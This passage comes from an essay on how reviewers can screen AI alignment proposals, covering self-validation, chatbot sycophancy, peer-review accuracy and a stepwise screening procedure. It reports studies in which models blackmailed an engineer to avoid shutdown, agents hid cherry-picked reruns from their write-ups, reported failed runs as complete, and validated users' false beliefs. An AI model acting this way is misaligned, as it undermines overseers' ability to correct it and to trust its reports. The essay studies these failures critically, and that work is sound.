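The author should also give a range that reflects the amount of evidence. Twelve failures in 30,000 trials are compatible with a true rate between about 1 in 4,800 and 1 in 1,400. This range applies only to attacks like those in the trial, so the author should describe them and say how the estimate would change if real attackers did something else.

Scores also need a comparison. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of harmful actions is not distinguishing them from harmless ones if it flags 95 per cent of those too. The author should report both rates, along with the results of a trivial rule such as "flag everything" and of the same model without the new method.

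An author should leave out any number they can't support. "We don't know how often all three layers fail together" is more useful to a developer than an unsupported estimate of one in a million, because the developer then knows which experiment to run next.

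## Whether a proposal can be validated by its own author, measure or AI system

Almost every safety proposal comes with evidence that its author produced. Some reviewers discount all of it, because people who want an idea to work are poor judges of whether it does. Others think this is too harsh, since somebody has to test an idea first and that is usually its author. Outside checks are rare, and none of the ten alignment papers Navaie examined cited one.

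The dispute is about self-referential validation, which takes three forms. In the simplest, the author judges the result. Suppose a researcher trains a model to be more honest, reads 200 of its answers and counts the honest ones. The researcher knows which model wrote the answers and expects it to be more honest, so will tend to count borderline answers as honest. The N-ray photographs had the same weakness, because the man moving the plate knew which image was which.

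An author can also grade a proposal using a score that the proposal defines. Whoever proposed the value coherence index could train a model to raise it and accurately report that it rose, but the index would probably have risen whether or not the model became safer.

In the newest form, an AI system that helped to write the proposal endorses it, as the chatbot did in that author's "Validation" section.

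### How much an approval is worth

An approval supports a claim only if true claims are more likely to get it than false ones. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely:

likelihood ratio = P(approval | claim true) / P(approval | claim false)

Suppose a chatbot approves 95 per cent of the sound proposals that users show it and 90 per cent of the unsound ones. Sound proposals are then about 1.06 times as likely to be approved as unsound ones. If 1 proposal in 100 is sound, the chatbot's approval raises the chance that a proposal is sound from 1 per cent to about 1.05 per cent. Suppose also that sound proposals pass some outside test 80 per cent of the time and unsound ones 5 per cent of the time. Sound proposals are 16 times as likely to pass this test, so a pass raises the chance from 1 per cent to about 14 per cent.

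Asking more chatbots doesn't help much. Even if the chatbots made their mistakes independently, ten approvals of this kind would raise the chance only from 1 to 1.7 per cent. Their mistakes probably aren't independent, because companies train chatbots in similar ways.

A rejection from the same chatbot is stronger evidence than an approval. It rejects 5 per cent of sound proposals and 10 per cent of unsound ones, so a rejection halves the odds that a proposal is sound. Authors' negative verdicts on their own work are likewise stronger evidence than their positive ones. When Google DeepMind's researchers reported that sparse autoencoders, which they had worked on, performed worse than simple probes, readers had good reason to believe them.

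But reviewers seldom see the rejections. An author whose chatbot finds a fatal flaw can rephrase the question or start a new conversation until it approves the proposal, then quote only the approval. If every author kept asking until they got a favourable answer, the ratio would be exactly 1, however good the chatbot was.

### What chatbots do with a supposed breakthrough

The figures of 95 and 90 per cent are invented, but there is evidence that chatbots approve of many things they shouldn't. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations, rated each relevant one from "none" to "severe" for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, and summarised groups of similar ones. One group, labelled "Pseudo-Scientific Breakthrough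 Validation in Physics and Mathematics", contained conversations of 15 to 60 exchanges. It was rated "moderate", the level for a chatbot that validates questionable beliefs.

Across all conversations rated moderate or severe, the most common problem was that Claude agreed with what the user already believed. It rarely invented things outright. In one group of conversations about medical pseudoscience, Claude dropped its caution after users pushed back, so its final approval partly reflected their persistence. In another group, users with grand spiritual claims treated each approval as independent confirmation and often cited other chatbots' answers too.

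Severe cases made up fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, and rates were much lower for technical subjects than for relationships. These rates are reassuring about chatbots in general but not about the proposals that reach a reviewer, because users are more likely to write a paper if a chatbot has called their idea a breakthrough.

The study is partly self-referential too, since Anthropic's models rated conversations with Anthropic's models. Sharma and colleagues compared the models' ratings with people's and found that more than 95 per cent were within one level of each other. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the scale has only four levels, and a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Publishing the prompts helps more, because other companies can repeat the analysis on their own chatbots.

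Flattery is much more common in conversations that have already gone wrong. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chat logs of people who had been through delusional spirals and found that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5 per cent of their messages. Users can also ask for enthusiasm. In an example from *DelusionEval* (2026), a user told Claude Opus 4 to be optimistic about a set of business ideas. The model offered to "remove the guardrails" and promoted one idea with the slogan "We broke RSA before quantum did", referring to a widely used form of encryption.

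Careful reasoning may not protect the user from a chatbot's sycophancy. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and found that even this user could become confident in a false belief. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reached a similar conclusion and tested it on people trying to discover a hidden rule with an AI system's help.

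An agreeable assistant can strengthen a user's false belief without lying. Suppose the hidden rule is "any three rising numbers", and the user suspects "three rising even numbers". The assistant offers 2, 4, 6 and then 10, 12, 14. Both examples fit the hidden rule, so the user becomes more confident, but neither could have exposed the mistake. Suggesting 1, 2, 3 would have exposed it, because that sequence fits the hidden rule but not the user's.

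*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* recommends that an author give the document to a chatbot that hasn't seen the idea, without saying whose work it is, and decide beforehand how much weight to give the reply. If the reply is critical, the author shouldn't take it back to the original chatbot, which may explain the criticism away. These precautions make the chatbot more likely to reject a bad idea, so its approval is better evidence that an idea is good.

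### Pseudoscience written to order

AI agents can now produce an entire study to support a claim. *PseudoBench* (2026) tested seven research agents on 200 pseudoscientific claims, including one about a perpetual motion machine. The claims came from Wikipedia and a Chinese forum for amateur science, and each was either unfalsifiable or contradicted well-established science. For each claim, an agent received supposed evidence and had to plan a study, carry it out and write a paper. The agents averaged between 3.5 and 14 minutes per paper.

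The language model GPT-5.4 then scored each paper from 0 to 100 on how much it looked like proper research, how faithfully it kept to the false claim, and how persuasive it was. An agent's "resistance" is 100 minus the average of these scores. The agent OpenClaw had the highest resistance, at 27.4 per cent.

OpenClaw openly refused 3 per cent of the tasks, and in 13.4 per cent of the rest it wrote a paper that substantially rejected the claim, so the 27.4 figure is not a refusal rate. Good writing also lowers the resistance score. An agent that perfectly debunked every claim would score 100 for quality and 0 for the other two, which gives a resistance of only 67.

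The researchers also told the agents to favour material that supported the claim and not to turn the task into a check of whether it was true, so the low scores partly reflect obedience. When they gave one agent, Codex, neutral instructions, the share of papers that substantially rejected the claim rose from 7 to 48.5 per cent, still less than half. An author who already believes in a theory will probably give instructions closer to the original ones.

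In PseudoBench, agents found false claims hardest to resist when they resembled real science. Papers on physics, engineering and earth science scored about 86 out of 100 for keeping the false claim intact, against about 74 for mathematics and mysticism. The researchers suggest that agents can check mathematics by calculating, and that mystical claims don't sound like science. Physics has formulas and models to build on, but there is often no quick way to refute the result. PseudoBench didn't include alignment proposals, but many of them contain equations and simulations and can't be refuted quickly, so they may be hard to resist for the same reason.

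The grader, GPT-5.4, was also the model inside six of the seven agents, so it was mostly grading its own work. To check its scores, the researchers had a person grade 100 of Codex's papers. The person's scores averaged 79.3 and GPT-5.4's averaged 76.3, and the two agreed closely on the individual criteria. The check was small, with one person grading one agent's papers, but it could have shown that GPT-5.4's scores were wrong.

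### AI agents that report on their own research

The agents in PseudoBench were following instructions to support a claim. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes how two models behaved when they had a real research problem and little success. The research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way to train a model. It compared their methods with a recent human technique that neither model had seen. Adjusted for speed, Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, and Fable 5's achieved no improvement.

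Their write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good. If luck typically moves a score by one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Fable 5's working notes described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted its own. Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were.

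Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. The problem was what the models had omitted, so a reviewer could have checked every sentence and still missed it. Epoch found it by reading the transcripts of the models' work. For any proposal, whether written by a person or a machine, a reviewer can at least ask how many runs the author made and whether the paper reports all of them.

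Criticism doesn't necessarily correct this. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' human authors grade the results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the same study, reports that the agents responded to negative feedback by adding caveats but keeping their unpromising ideas. They also ignored instructions about how often to consult AI reviewing tools.

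### Two kinds of training with the same score

A second measure can change the verdict on a method, as a case from alignment research shows. In fictional test scenarios, models from several companies had sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training Anthropic's models not to do this. Before the extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of trials, averaged over three tests of whether it would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

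The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, in which an AI assistant resisted temptation. Misbehaviour fell only to 15 per cent. When they improved the examples so that the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, misbehaviour fell to about 3 per cent. More examples reduced it to about 1 per cent. Anyone who looked only at these tests would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

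But this training did not reduce misbehaviour in the researchers' broader automated audit, which used situations unlike the training examples. The company's released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training had included scenarios like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training had not included such scenarios.

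The researchers then tried conversations in which Claude advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma, so the AI system itself had nothing to gain and no action to take. This training matched the best result on the tests with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. In another experiment, training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

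Both the scenarios and the advice had reduced the score on the original tests to about 1 per cent. That score was about equally likely whether the training had taught something general or only how to handle those tests, but the audit could distinguish between the two. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases similar to those in a test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much, so developers who train this way lose a measure they might have needed.

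The audit was independent of the training but not of Anthropic, which also built the models and the tests. Kutasov and colleagues call for other laboratories to replicate the work, and Anthropic has described a similar audit as only a proxy for real-world misalignment. An outside laboratory might find that the advice works less well on its own models, or that the audit misses a kind of misbehaviour nobody at Anthropic had thought of.

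Even outside evaluators can be only partly independent. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account, as METR disclosed at the top of its post. A favourable report is weaker evidence if the company could have blocked an unfavourable one. But METR saw the model's raw reasoning, which OpenAI might not have shown to a critic who refused such terms.

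### New fields have to start somewhere

Defenders of home-made measures reply that a new field has no others. Early makers of thermometers couldn't check their instruments against the true temperature, because nobody had another way to measure it. If self-referential validation were always worthless, they could never have started.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers against each other, without an outside standard. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer was reliable, instruments of that type should agree. Mercury thermometers failed this test because those made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely, even when he filled them to different pressures.

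Authors may invent their own measures, but they need a test that the measure could fail. Consistency is a good first check, though it is easier to achieve than accuracy. Two laboratories that computed the value coherence index from the same moral dilemmas would get the same number even if the index had nothing to do with safety.

### What turns an internal check into evidence

A held-out test uses cases that the author sets aside at the start and doesn't look at until the method is final. It is better to set aside two collections, one similar to the training cases and one different, as Anthropic researchers did in an experiment in which weak models taught stronger ones. The similar cases show whether the model has only memorised its examples. The different cases are needed because a method can do well on similar cases and still fail on different ones, as the blackmail tests showed.

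Predicting results in advance guards against authors who keep trying until something works. Suppose an author tests 20 versions of a worthless index, each with a 5 per cent chance of appearing to succeed. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one appears to succeed is 64 per cent. Naming a single version and its expected result beforehand brings the chance back down to 5 per cent. The author should also fix the number of runs beforehand, which would have exposed what Sol and Fable 5 did.

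Independent replication means that people with no stake in the proposal get the same result from its written description. It can catch mistakes and generous judgements that the author can't see. But recomputing a score confirms only the score, so ideally these people should choose their own test of what the score is supposed to measure.

Its author could test the value coherence index without waiting for the field to agree on a measure of safety. Suppose the author defines the index by consistency on 500 moral dilemmas, scores ten models, and predicts that the three with the lowest scores will break their instructions most often. A second group, which hasn't seen the scores, writes its own tasks and finds which three models break their instructions most often. A worthless index would pick the same three by luck 1 time in 120. If a sound index would pick them half the time, the likelihood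 ratio is 60, and a correct prediction would raise a 1 per cent chance that the index is sound to about 38 per cent.

A success might still reflect only general capability, since more capable models may be both more consistent and better at following instructions. The second group could check this by repeating the comparison among models of similar ability.

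## Whether reviewers can detect an error that is well presented

Every way of screening a proposal depends at some point on a person's judgement. Someone has to decide whether a definition means anything, whether a test was fair, or whether a theorem's assumptions fit the real system. A proposal that is wrong but well presented might mislead that person. Researchers have run several experiments on how easily this happens, though few involve alignment.

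### A meaningless equation

Eriksson, who had moved from pure mathematics into social science, suspected that people in that field were too impressed by equations. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to read two abstracts from published papers, one about food sharing in the Torres Strait and one about the job prospects of former prisoners, and to rate the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

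Eriksson randomly chose one of the two abstracts and added a sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The sentence contained an equation and the claim that a mathematical model "is developed to describe sequential effects". Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for. The sentence still raised the average rating by 4.7 points, though not in every field.

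| Field of degree | Participants | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

The gains in the last two rows were statistically significant. General experience didn't weaken the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

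The average effect was small, about a fifth of the usual spread in ratings. Participants earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work, so the experiment resembles a quick first screen more than a full review. Most alignment reviewers have technical training, and a stray equation probably wouldn't impress them. But alignment proposals also borrow from other fields. Eriksson cites a 2008 experiment by Weisberg and colleagues in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychology more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists. A computer scientist who can spot bad mathematics may be as impressed by bad neuroscience as other non-experts are.

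### Errors planted in medical papers

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) tested whether 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal, could find specific errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers, and between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. Reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers. Training some of the reviewers had only small effects.

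If three reviewers each independently find a third of the errors, together they will find about 70 per cent of them, or fewer if some errors are hard for everyone to find.

*Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites another study, which is closer to the problem of pseudo-rigour. Reviewers read an invented manuscript, and 68 per cent of them didn't realise that the results failed to support the conclusions.

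Scoring reviewers by how many errors they report can make them look worse than they are. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor at Oxford, was an unwitting reviewer in a similar *BMJ* test with eight planted errors. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, Greenhalgh recalls telling the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, naming three fatal flaws, and offering to list more if the editors wanted them, but they never asked. A reviewer can therefore reach the right verdict and still score low. But this is a weaker excuse for the 68 per cent, since a reviewer who stops early should at least mention that the conclusions don't follow.

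Checklists seem to help reviewers catch omissions. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a study in which 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial used an online tool to check nine points, including whether a trial's authors had switched its main outcome. They judged 6.39 of the nine correctly on average, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual review. An alignment reviewer could check in the same way whether a proposal has a threat model or a comparison. A wrong argument is harder to notice, because the proposal may still have every required part.

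### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014 and 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers in 2014. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) gives the 2021 figure as 203 of 882, or 23 per cent. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed about 35 per cent. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

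Much of the disagreement between committees reflects taste. When the organisers asked senior reviewers about the split decisions in 2021, 48 per cent of the answers described the paper as borderline. But in some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. The conference eventually decided that four papers accepted by one committee had fatal flaws, and rejected them.

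Cortes and Lawrence also followed the 2014 papers for the next seven years. Reviewers' scores predicted citations for rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, but not for accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones, which matches the record of the medical journals that turned away their most cited papers. They add that agreement wouldn't prove the committees right, since two committees that only counted references would always agree. Alignment reviewers who all admired the same style would also agree, without necessarily being right.

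### When a language model is the reviewer

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, simulated a conference with large language models (LLMs) as reviewers. They collected 100 human-written papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, and an AI agent wrote 100 more from the same keywords. The LLM reviewers accepted 78 per cent of the LLM-written papers and 49 per cent of the human ones. LLM reviewers often accept fabricated papers, and the LLM-written papers in this study were partly fabricated because the agent had predicted the results of its experiments without running them.

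Li and colleagues tested whether the LLM papers scored higher because they were better in other ways. They chose the 15 same-topic pairs whose scores differed most, in which the LLM papers averaged 6.5 and the human papers 5.7. If quality explained the gap, people should have preferred the LLM papers most strongly in these pairs, but human judges chose the human paper 56.7 per cent of the time and the LLM paper 33.3 per cent.

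Fifteen pairs are too few to prove much, but in a different test the researchers had a language model reword human papers paragraph by paragraph without changing their content. With 40 per cent of the text reworded, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, close to the 6 needed for acceptance. So style accounted for at least part of the LLM papers' advantage.

The LLM reviewers also tended to give lower scores to human-written papers with more negative words in their abstracts, and those words were often there because the papers were about bias, risks or attacks. This could be a serious problem in AI safety, where a good paper often reports that something doesn't work. *PseudoBench* suggests that an author can easily get the opposite kind of paper, one that confidently supports a false claim.

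The sociologist Harry Collins, who has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, tested LLMs on an invented discovery (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026, *Large language models eroding science understanding*). He told several models that the LIGO detectors had recorded a black hole of 1,000 solar masses spiralling together with a neutron star of 10 solar masses, and asked them to write it up for a physics journal. A neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models pointed this out. None pointed out that LIGO couldn't detect a black hole that heavy, because the signal's frequency would be too low. Collins hadn't asked the models to look for errors, and they might have done better if he had.

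Collins and colleagues also made a version of ChatGPT that promoted fringe physics. Physicists chose ten papers on each of two topics from viXra, a website for alternative theories. The team uploaded the papers and told the chatbot to treat them as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. On one topic, the fine-structure constant, two experts gave ordinary ChatGPT's answers between 6 and 10 marks out of 10. They gave most of the fringe version's answers 0 or 1, though these were just as fluent. The instructions made low marks likely. But an author who explains a theory to a chatbot for weeks does something similar by accident, because the conversation fills up with the theory's assumptions.

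Newer systems find more errors, at least of some kinds. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert contradictions into 257 AI conference papers, producing 1,164 altered versions. Their best review system outlined each paper, reread it critically and then wrote a review. It caught more than 70 per cent of the contradictions in papers' main claims in at least one of four attempts, about four times as many as the next best system.

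Teo and colleagues then tried the system on papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv because of real errors. It identified the exact error in 16 per cent and raised a similar concern in 26 per cent. Most of these papers were in mathematics and physics, which the system wasn't designed for, but the kind of error probably matters too. A reader can find a planted contradiction by comparing two sentences in the paper, whereas a false lemma may be consistent with everything else in it. The system ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which is now well behind the best models, so current ones would probably do better.

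### A review that worked

Some reviewers do reject impressive-looking work for the right reasons, as the referees did in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model is given unfamiliar data. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then refereed the agents' work.

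The agents had searched the literature, run hundreds of experiments and written complete papers. The reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on unfamiliar data, pointed out that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no such signal could work. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, thought the results came from choices made after the fact. Both also identified what was worth keeping, including a minor but interesting result about training a model on a misaligned style.

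Nguyen and Africa had each spent months on the same question, an advantage few referees have. They also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the agents' weaknesses weren't peculiar to one model. But the papers were poorly written, and Africa gave the one he reviewed 1 out of 4 for clarity, so this was an easy test of whether experts can see past good presentation. Since neither paper was good, we also can't tell how well they would recognise a good one.

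### Is it worth asking a fresh chatbot?

Kirgis's experiment is also relevant to eggsyntax's advice to show an idea to a chatbot that hasn't seen it before. The agents could send drafts to a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and a review form. In about 15 rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance. Its final reviews raised most of the experts' main objections, including hand-picked test cases and a sweeping conclusion from six statistics. But it listed them among many trivial complaints, and the agents gave both similar weight. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

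A fresh chatbot can therefore produce useful criticism, though Kirgis and colleagues note that this one may reject everything. Its failure to find a problem is much weaker evidence, as is any chatbot's approval. Suppose it raises the real problem in 26 per cent of flawed proposals, as on the withdrawn papers, and invents a fatal flaw in 5 per cent of sound ones. If 1 proposal in 100 is sound, then a proposal in which the chatbot finds nothing wrong still has only a 1.3 per cent chance of being sound.

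So eggsyntax's advice is good, but the author should use the chatbot to find problems, not to get approval. Since LLM reviewers favour LLM prose, it would help to submit a plain list of the claim, definitions and evidence in the author's own words. The author can also test the chatbot with a copy that contains a deliberate mistake, which a good critic should catch, and with a sound paper from the same field, to check that it doesn't condemn everything.

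### Is judging alignment research easier than producing it?

In the 2022 essay *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, suggested building an AI system just good enough to help people find better alignment techniques, instead of trying to solve alignment once and for all. This plan requires people to recognise good research when an AI system produces it. Leike argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation, and he applied this to academic research, including alignment, in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*.

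People can often check work that they couldn't have done themselves. In the LessWrong discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, defenders of the idea said this is true in mathematics, physics and computer science, even for informal arguments. They accepted that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work if the review is short, but they expected this to change as reviews get longer and informed critics point out holes. They also argued that if reviewers couldn't recognise good proposals, good proposals from people wouldn't be adopted either.

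Leike added that accepting bad research is a much worse mistake here than rejecting good research, because an AI system can always produce more. The usual worry about screening is that it will reject a human author's one good idea, which may be irreplaceable, but reviewers of AI research can be very strict.

Critics replied that an AI system trained to earn reviewers' approval will learn whatever earns it, including ways to fool them. Suppose 10 per cent of its proposals are sound, and reviewers approve 90 per cent of the sound ones and 20 per cent of the flawed ones. A third of the approved proposals are then sound. If training makes the flawed proposals more persuasive, so that reviewers approve 80 per cent of them, the overall approval rate triples from 27 to 81 per cent. The developer might take this for progress, but only 11 per cent of the approved proposals are now sound.

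Reviewers who catch human authors' errors may still miss well-presented errors in an AI system's proposals. The mistakes in people's proposals are usually honest, and nobody has selected them for being hard to notice. A human researcher can also see some of the reasoning that led to an idea, whereas an AI system's account of its own work may be unreliable. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which 641 of 849 failed runs by AI agents ended with a message that the work was complete.

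One critic also made a counting argument. Of all possible short documents, perhaps 2<sup>200</sup> would look like promising alignment proposals but only 2<sup>100</sup> would be correct, so a promising one picked at random would almost certainly be bad. A defender answered that the same argument would apply to human authors, yet some of their promising work is good. This answer is convincing because neither people nor AI systems choose documents at random. The counting argument doesn't account for what the system learned to aim for, which is what matters.

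A better argument against Leike is that judging is easy mainly in fields that already have precise concepts, and alignment mostly lacks them. Another commenter gave the example of the cipher AES. Cryptographers had spent perhaps ten times as much effort learning how to judge ciphers as they spent designing AES, and they still couldn't prove it secure. The example looks even stronger now that an AI model has improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES.

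The two sides partly have different tasks in mind. Confirming a flaw that somebody has pointed out is usually easier than finding it, but confirming that no flaw exists can be harder than writing the proposal. The attack on SIKE, for example, was easy to confirm but had taken experts years to find. Leike himself doubted that unaided people could reliably keep out every bad proposal. He was more optimistic about people with AI assistants that search for flaws, such as in debate. If the assistants found the flaws that matter, people would only have to confirm them.

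Whether reviewers can detect an error also depends on the kind of research. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, argues that much alignment research resembles biology or computer science, where people have a decent record of judging results, and that their record in philosophy is worse. A reviewer can rerun an experiment on a monitor, but can't check an argument about how a superintelligent system would reason in the same way.

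If Leike is right, developers can hand a large share of alignment research to AI systems early, train those systems on reviewers' ratings, and spend most human effort on reviewing. They could also tolerate some mistakes while models are still fairly weak. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Leike argues that safeguards can improve step by step along with the models.

If the critics are right, training AI systems on reviewers' ratings would fill the field with persuasive errors. Developers should then start by giving AI systems work whose results people can check, such as experiments, formal proofs and attacks on existing proposals. For conceptual work, one commenter suggested training the systems to imitate good human research instead of rewarding whatever reviewers like. People would also have to do more of the conceptual work themselves before relying on AI systems.

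### An experiment to settle it

A fair experiment has to compare judging with producing on the same scale. Organisers could train small models to pursue a hidden goal. Some teams of researchers would have 40 hours to devise a method that removes the goal. Equally skilled teams would have the same time to study ten finished proposals and choose one, or reject all ten. The judging teams couldn't run the methods, because the experiment is about judgement. Since the organisers know the goal, they could test afterwards whether a method worked.

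AI systems would write all ten proposals in each set. In half of the sets, the flawed proposals would contain ordinary mistakes. In the rest, the organisers would have trained the AI system to get flawed proposals past earlier reviewers. Some sets would contain no working method, to show how often judges accept a bad proposal when they should reject them all. Half of the judging teams would have an AI critic.

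If the judging teams end up with a working method more often than the producing teams, even when the proposals are persuasive, Leike's claim holds for this kind of problem. If they do so only when the flaws are ordinary mistakes, the critics are right about the danger of training on approval. If the AI critic restores the judging teams' advantage, Leike's weaker claim still holds.

For each condition, the organisers would need about 100 sets that contain no working method. If judges accepted a bad proposal in 20 of those 100, the true rate would probably be between about 13 and 29 per cent. The organisers should also repeat the experiment with stronger models, which may write more persuasive proposals as well as better criticism.

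## How to screen an alignment proposal, step by step

Each of the five views offers at least one useful check, but some checks take much longer than others. A reviewer can restate a claim in five minutes, while a serious attack on the proposal takes experts days. It makes sense to run the quickest checks first, stop at the first one the proposal fails, and tell the author why it failed.

| Step | Time | Mistake it tends to cause | What to tell the author |
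|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate the claim and threat model in one sentence | 5 minutes | Turning an unfamiliar idea into a familiar one, then rejecting that | "This is your claim as I read it. Which system could fail, and how?" |
| 2. Replace coined terms with their definitions | 10 minutes | Penalising an outsider's words and excusing the field's own | "You never say how to measure this." |
| 3. Check the standing objections | 15 minutes | Accepting a fluent paragraph as an answer | "This defeated similar proposals. Why doesn't it defeat yours?" |
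| 4. List the assumptions and recompute the main number | 30 minutes | Missing an assumption that nobody wrote down | "Your figure is right only if this is true. How do you know?" |
| 5. Name the result that would sink the proposal, and the cheapest test for it | 30 minutes | Rejecting a definition or a tool because it predicts nothing | "What result would make you give this up?" |
| 6. Find out who else has checked it | 10 minutes | Rejecting almost everything new | "Here is a check that another group could run." |
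| 7. Ask experts to attack it | 2 days | Passing whatever the experts can't see through | The attack itself, or what they tried and for how long |

The times are rough guesses for a reviewer who knows the field. Suppose 300 proposals arrive in a year, and 60 stop at the first step, 100 at the second, 60 at the third, 30 at the fourth and 20 at the fifth. The reviewers spend about 170 hours, or 21 working days, on the first six steps, and 60 days attacking the 30 proposals that remain. Attacking all 300 would take 600 days.

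### How to run the steps

DARPA, the American defence research agency, assesses its research programmes with the *Heilmeier Catechism*, eight questions written by George Heilmeier, who directed the agency from 1975 to 1977. To answer the first, researchers must state their objectives with "absolutely no jargon". An alignment reviewer can write this statement for the author, but should check it with the author if there is any doubt, because misreading the objectives would spoil every later step of the screening.

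Half-formed ideas need some leeway in the substitution test. In its contest, the Alignment Research Center accepted a broad, informal idea if the entrant also gave one specific version the judges could understand precisely. This seems a good rule for any reviewer because it lets an author be vague about the general theory but still gives critics something definite to examine.

The Alignment Research Center also had a quick way to find objections that weren't on any list. If an author proposes to train a model to raise some score, the reviewer imagines a model that selects every output solely to raise that score. The author then has to explain why training wouldn't produce such a model, or why the method would work even if it did. During the contest, the organisers could add new counterexamples to the public list, and later entrants had to address those too.

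Heilmeier's last question is what the "mid-term and final 'exams'" are. The mid-term is useful because an author can often find out with little work that an idea is failing. For a tool or a definition, the exam tests whether it does its job.

A reviewer shouldn't reject a proposal for lacking outside checks, since that rule would have excluded all ten papers in Navaie's pilot. But whether a proposal has them should affect how much the reviewer trusts the reported results and what the experts attack first.

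An author whose proposal fails a step should get one chance to revise it, and the reviewer can then resume at that step. A standard reply that gives a reason is more useful to an author than silence. The Alignment Research Center used one to say that an entry might qualify if it were clearer and dealt with a named issue, and another to admit that the judges couldn't easily understand the proposal.

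### The value coherence index

The phrase "misaligned actions" in the invented proposal suggests that the threat is an agent with unintended goals, not one that attackers have tricked. The reviewer can therefore restate the claim: if a language-model agent has a high value coherence index and runs behind a filter, a monitor and an action check, fewer than one in a million of its actions will serve a goal its developers didn't intend.

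The proposal then fails the substitution test about 15 minutes in, and the reviewer asks for instructions that two strangers could follow to compute the index.

Suppose the author returns with the definition based on 500 moral dilemmas, each in two wordings, and excludes models that refuse to answer. A model might still recognise the dilemmas as a test, so the author could put the same dilemmas into ordinary work, such as a request to draft an email. If a model is consistent on 95 per cent of the bare questions but only 70 per cent of the disguised ones, the questionnaire poorly reflects how it behaves at work. The author agrees to report both figures and use the lower one.

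Next, the author deletes the one-in-a-million figure because they can't afford a trial to test whether the layers fail independently. The claim is now only that, among models of similar ability, those with a low index break their instructions more often.

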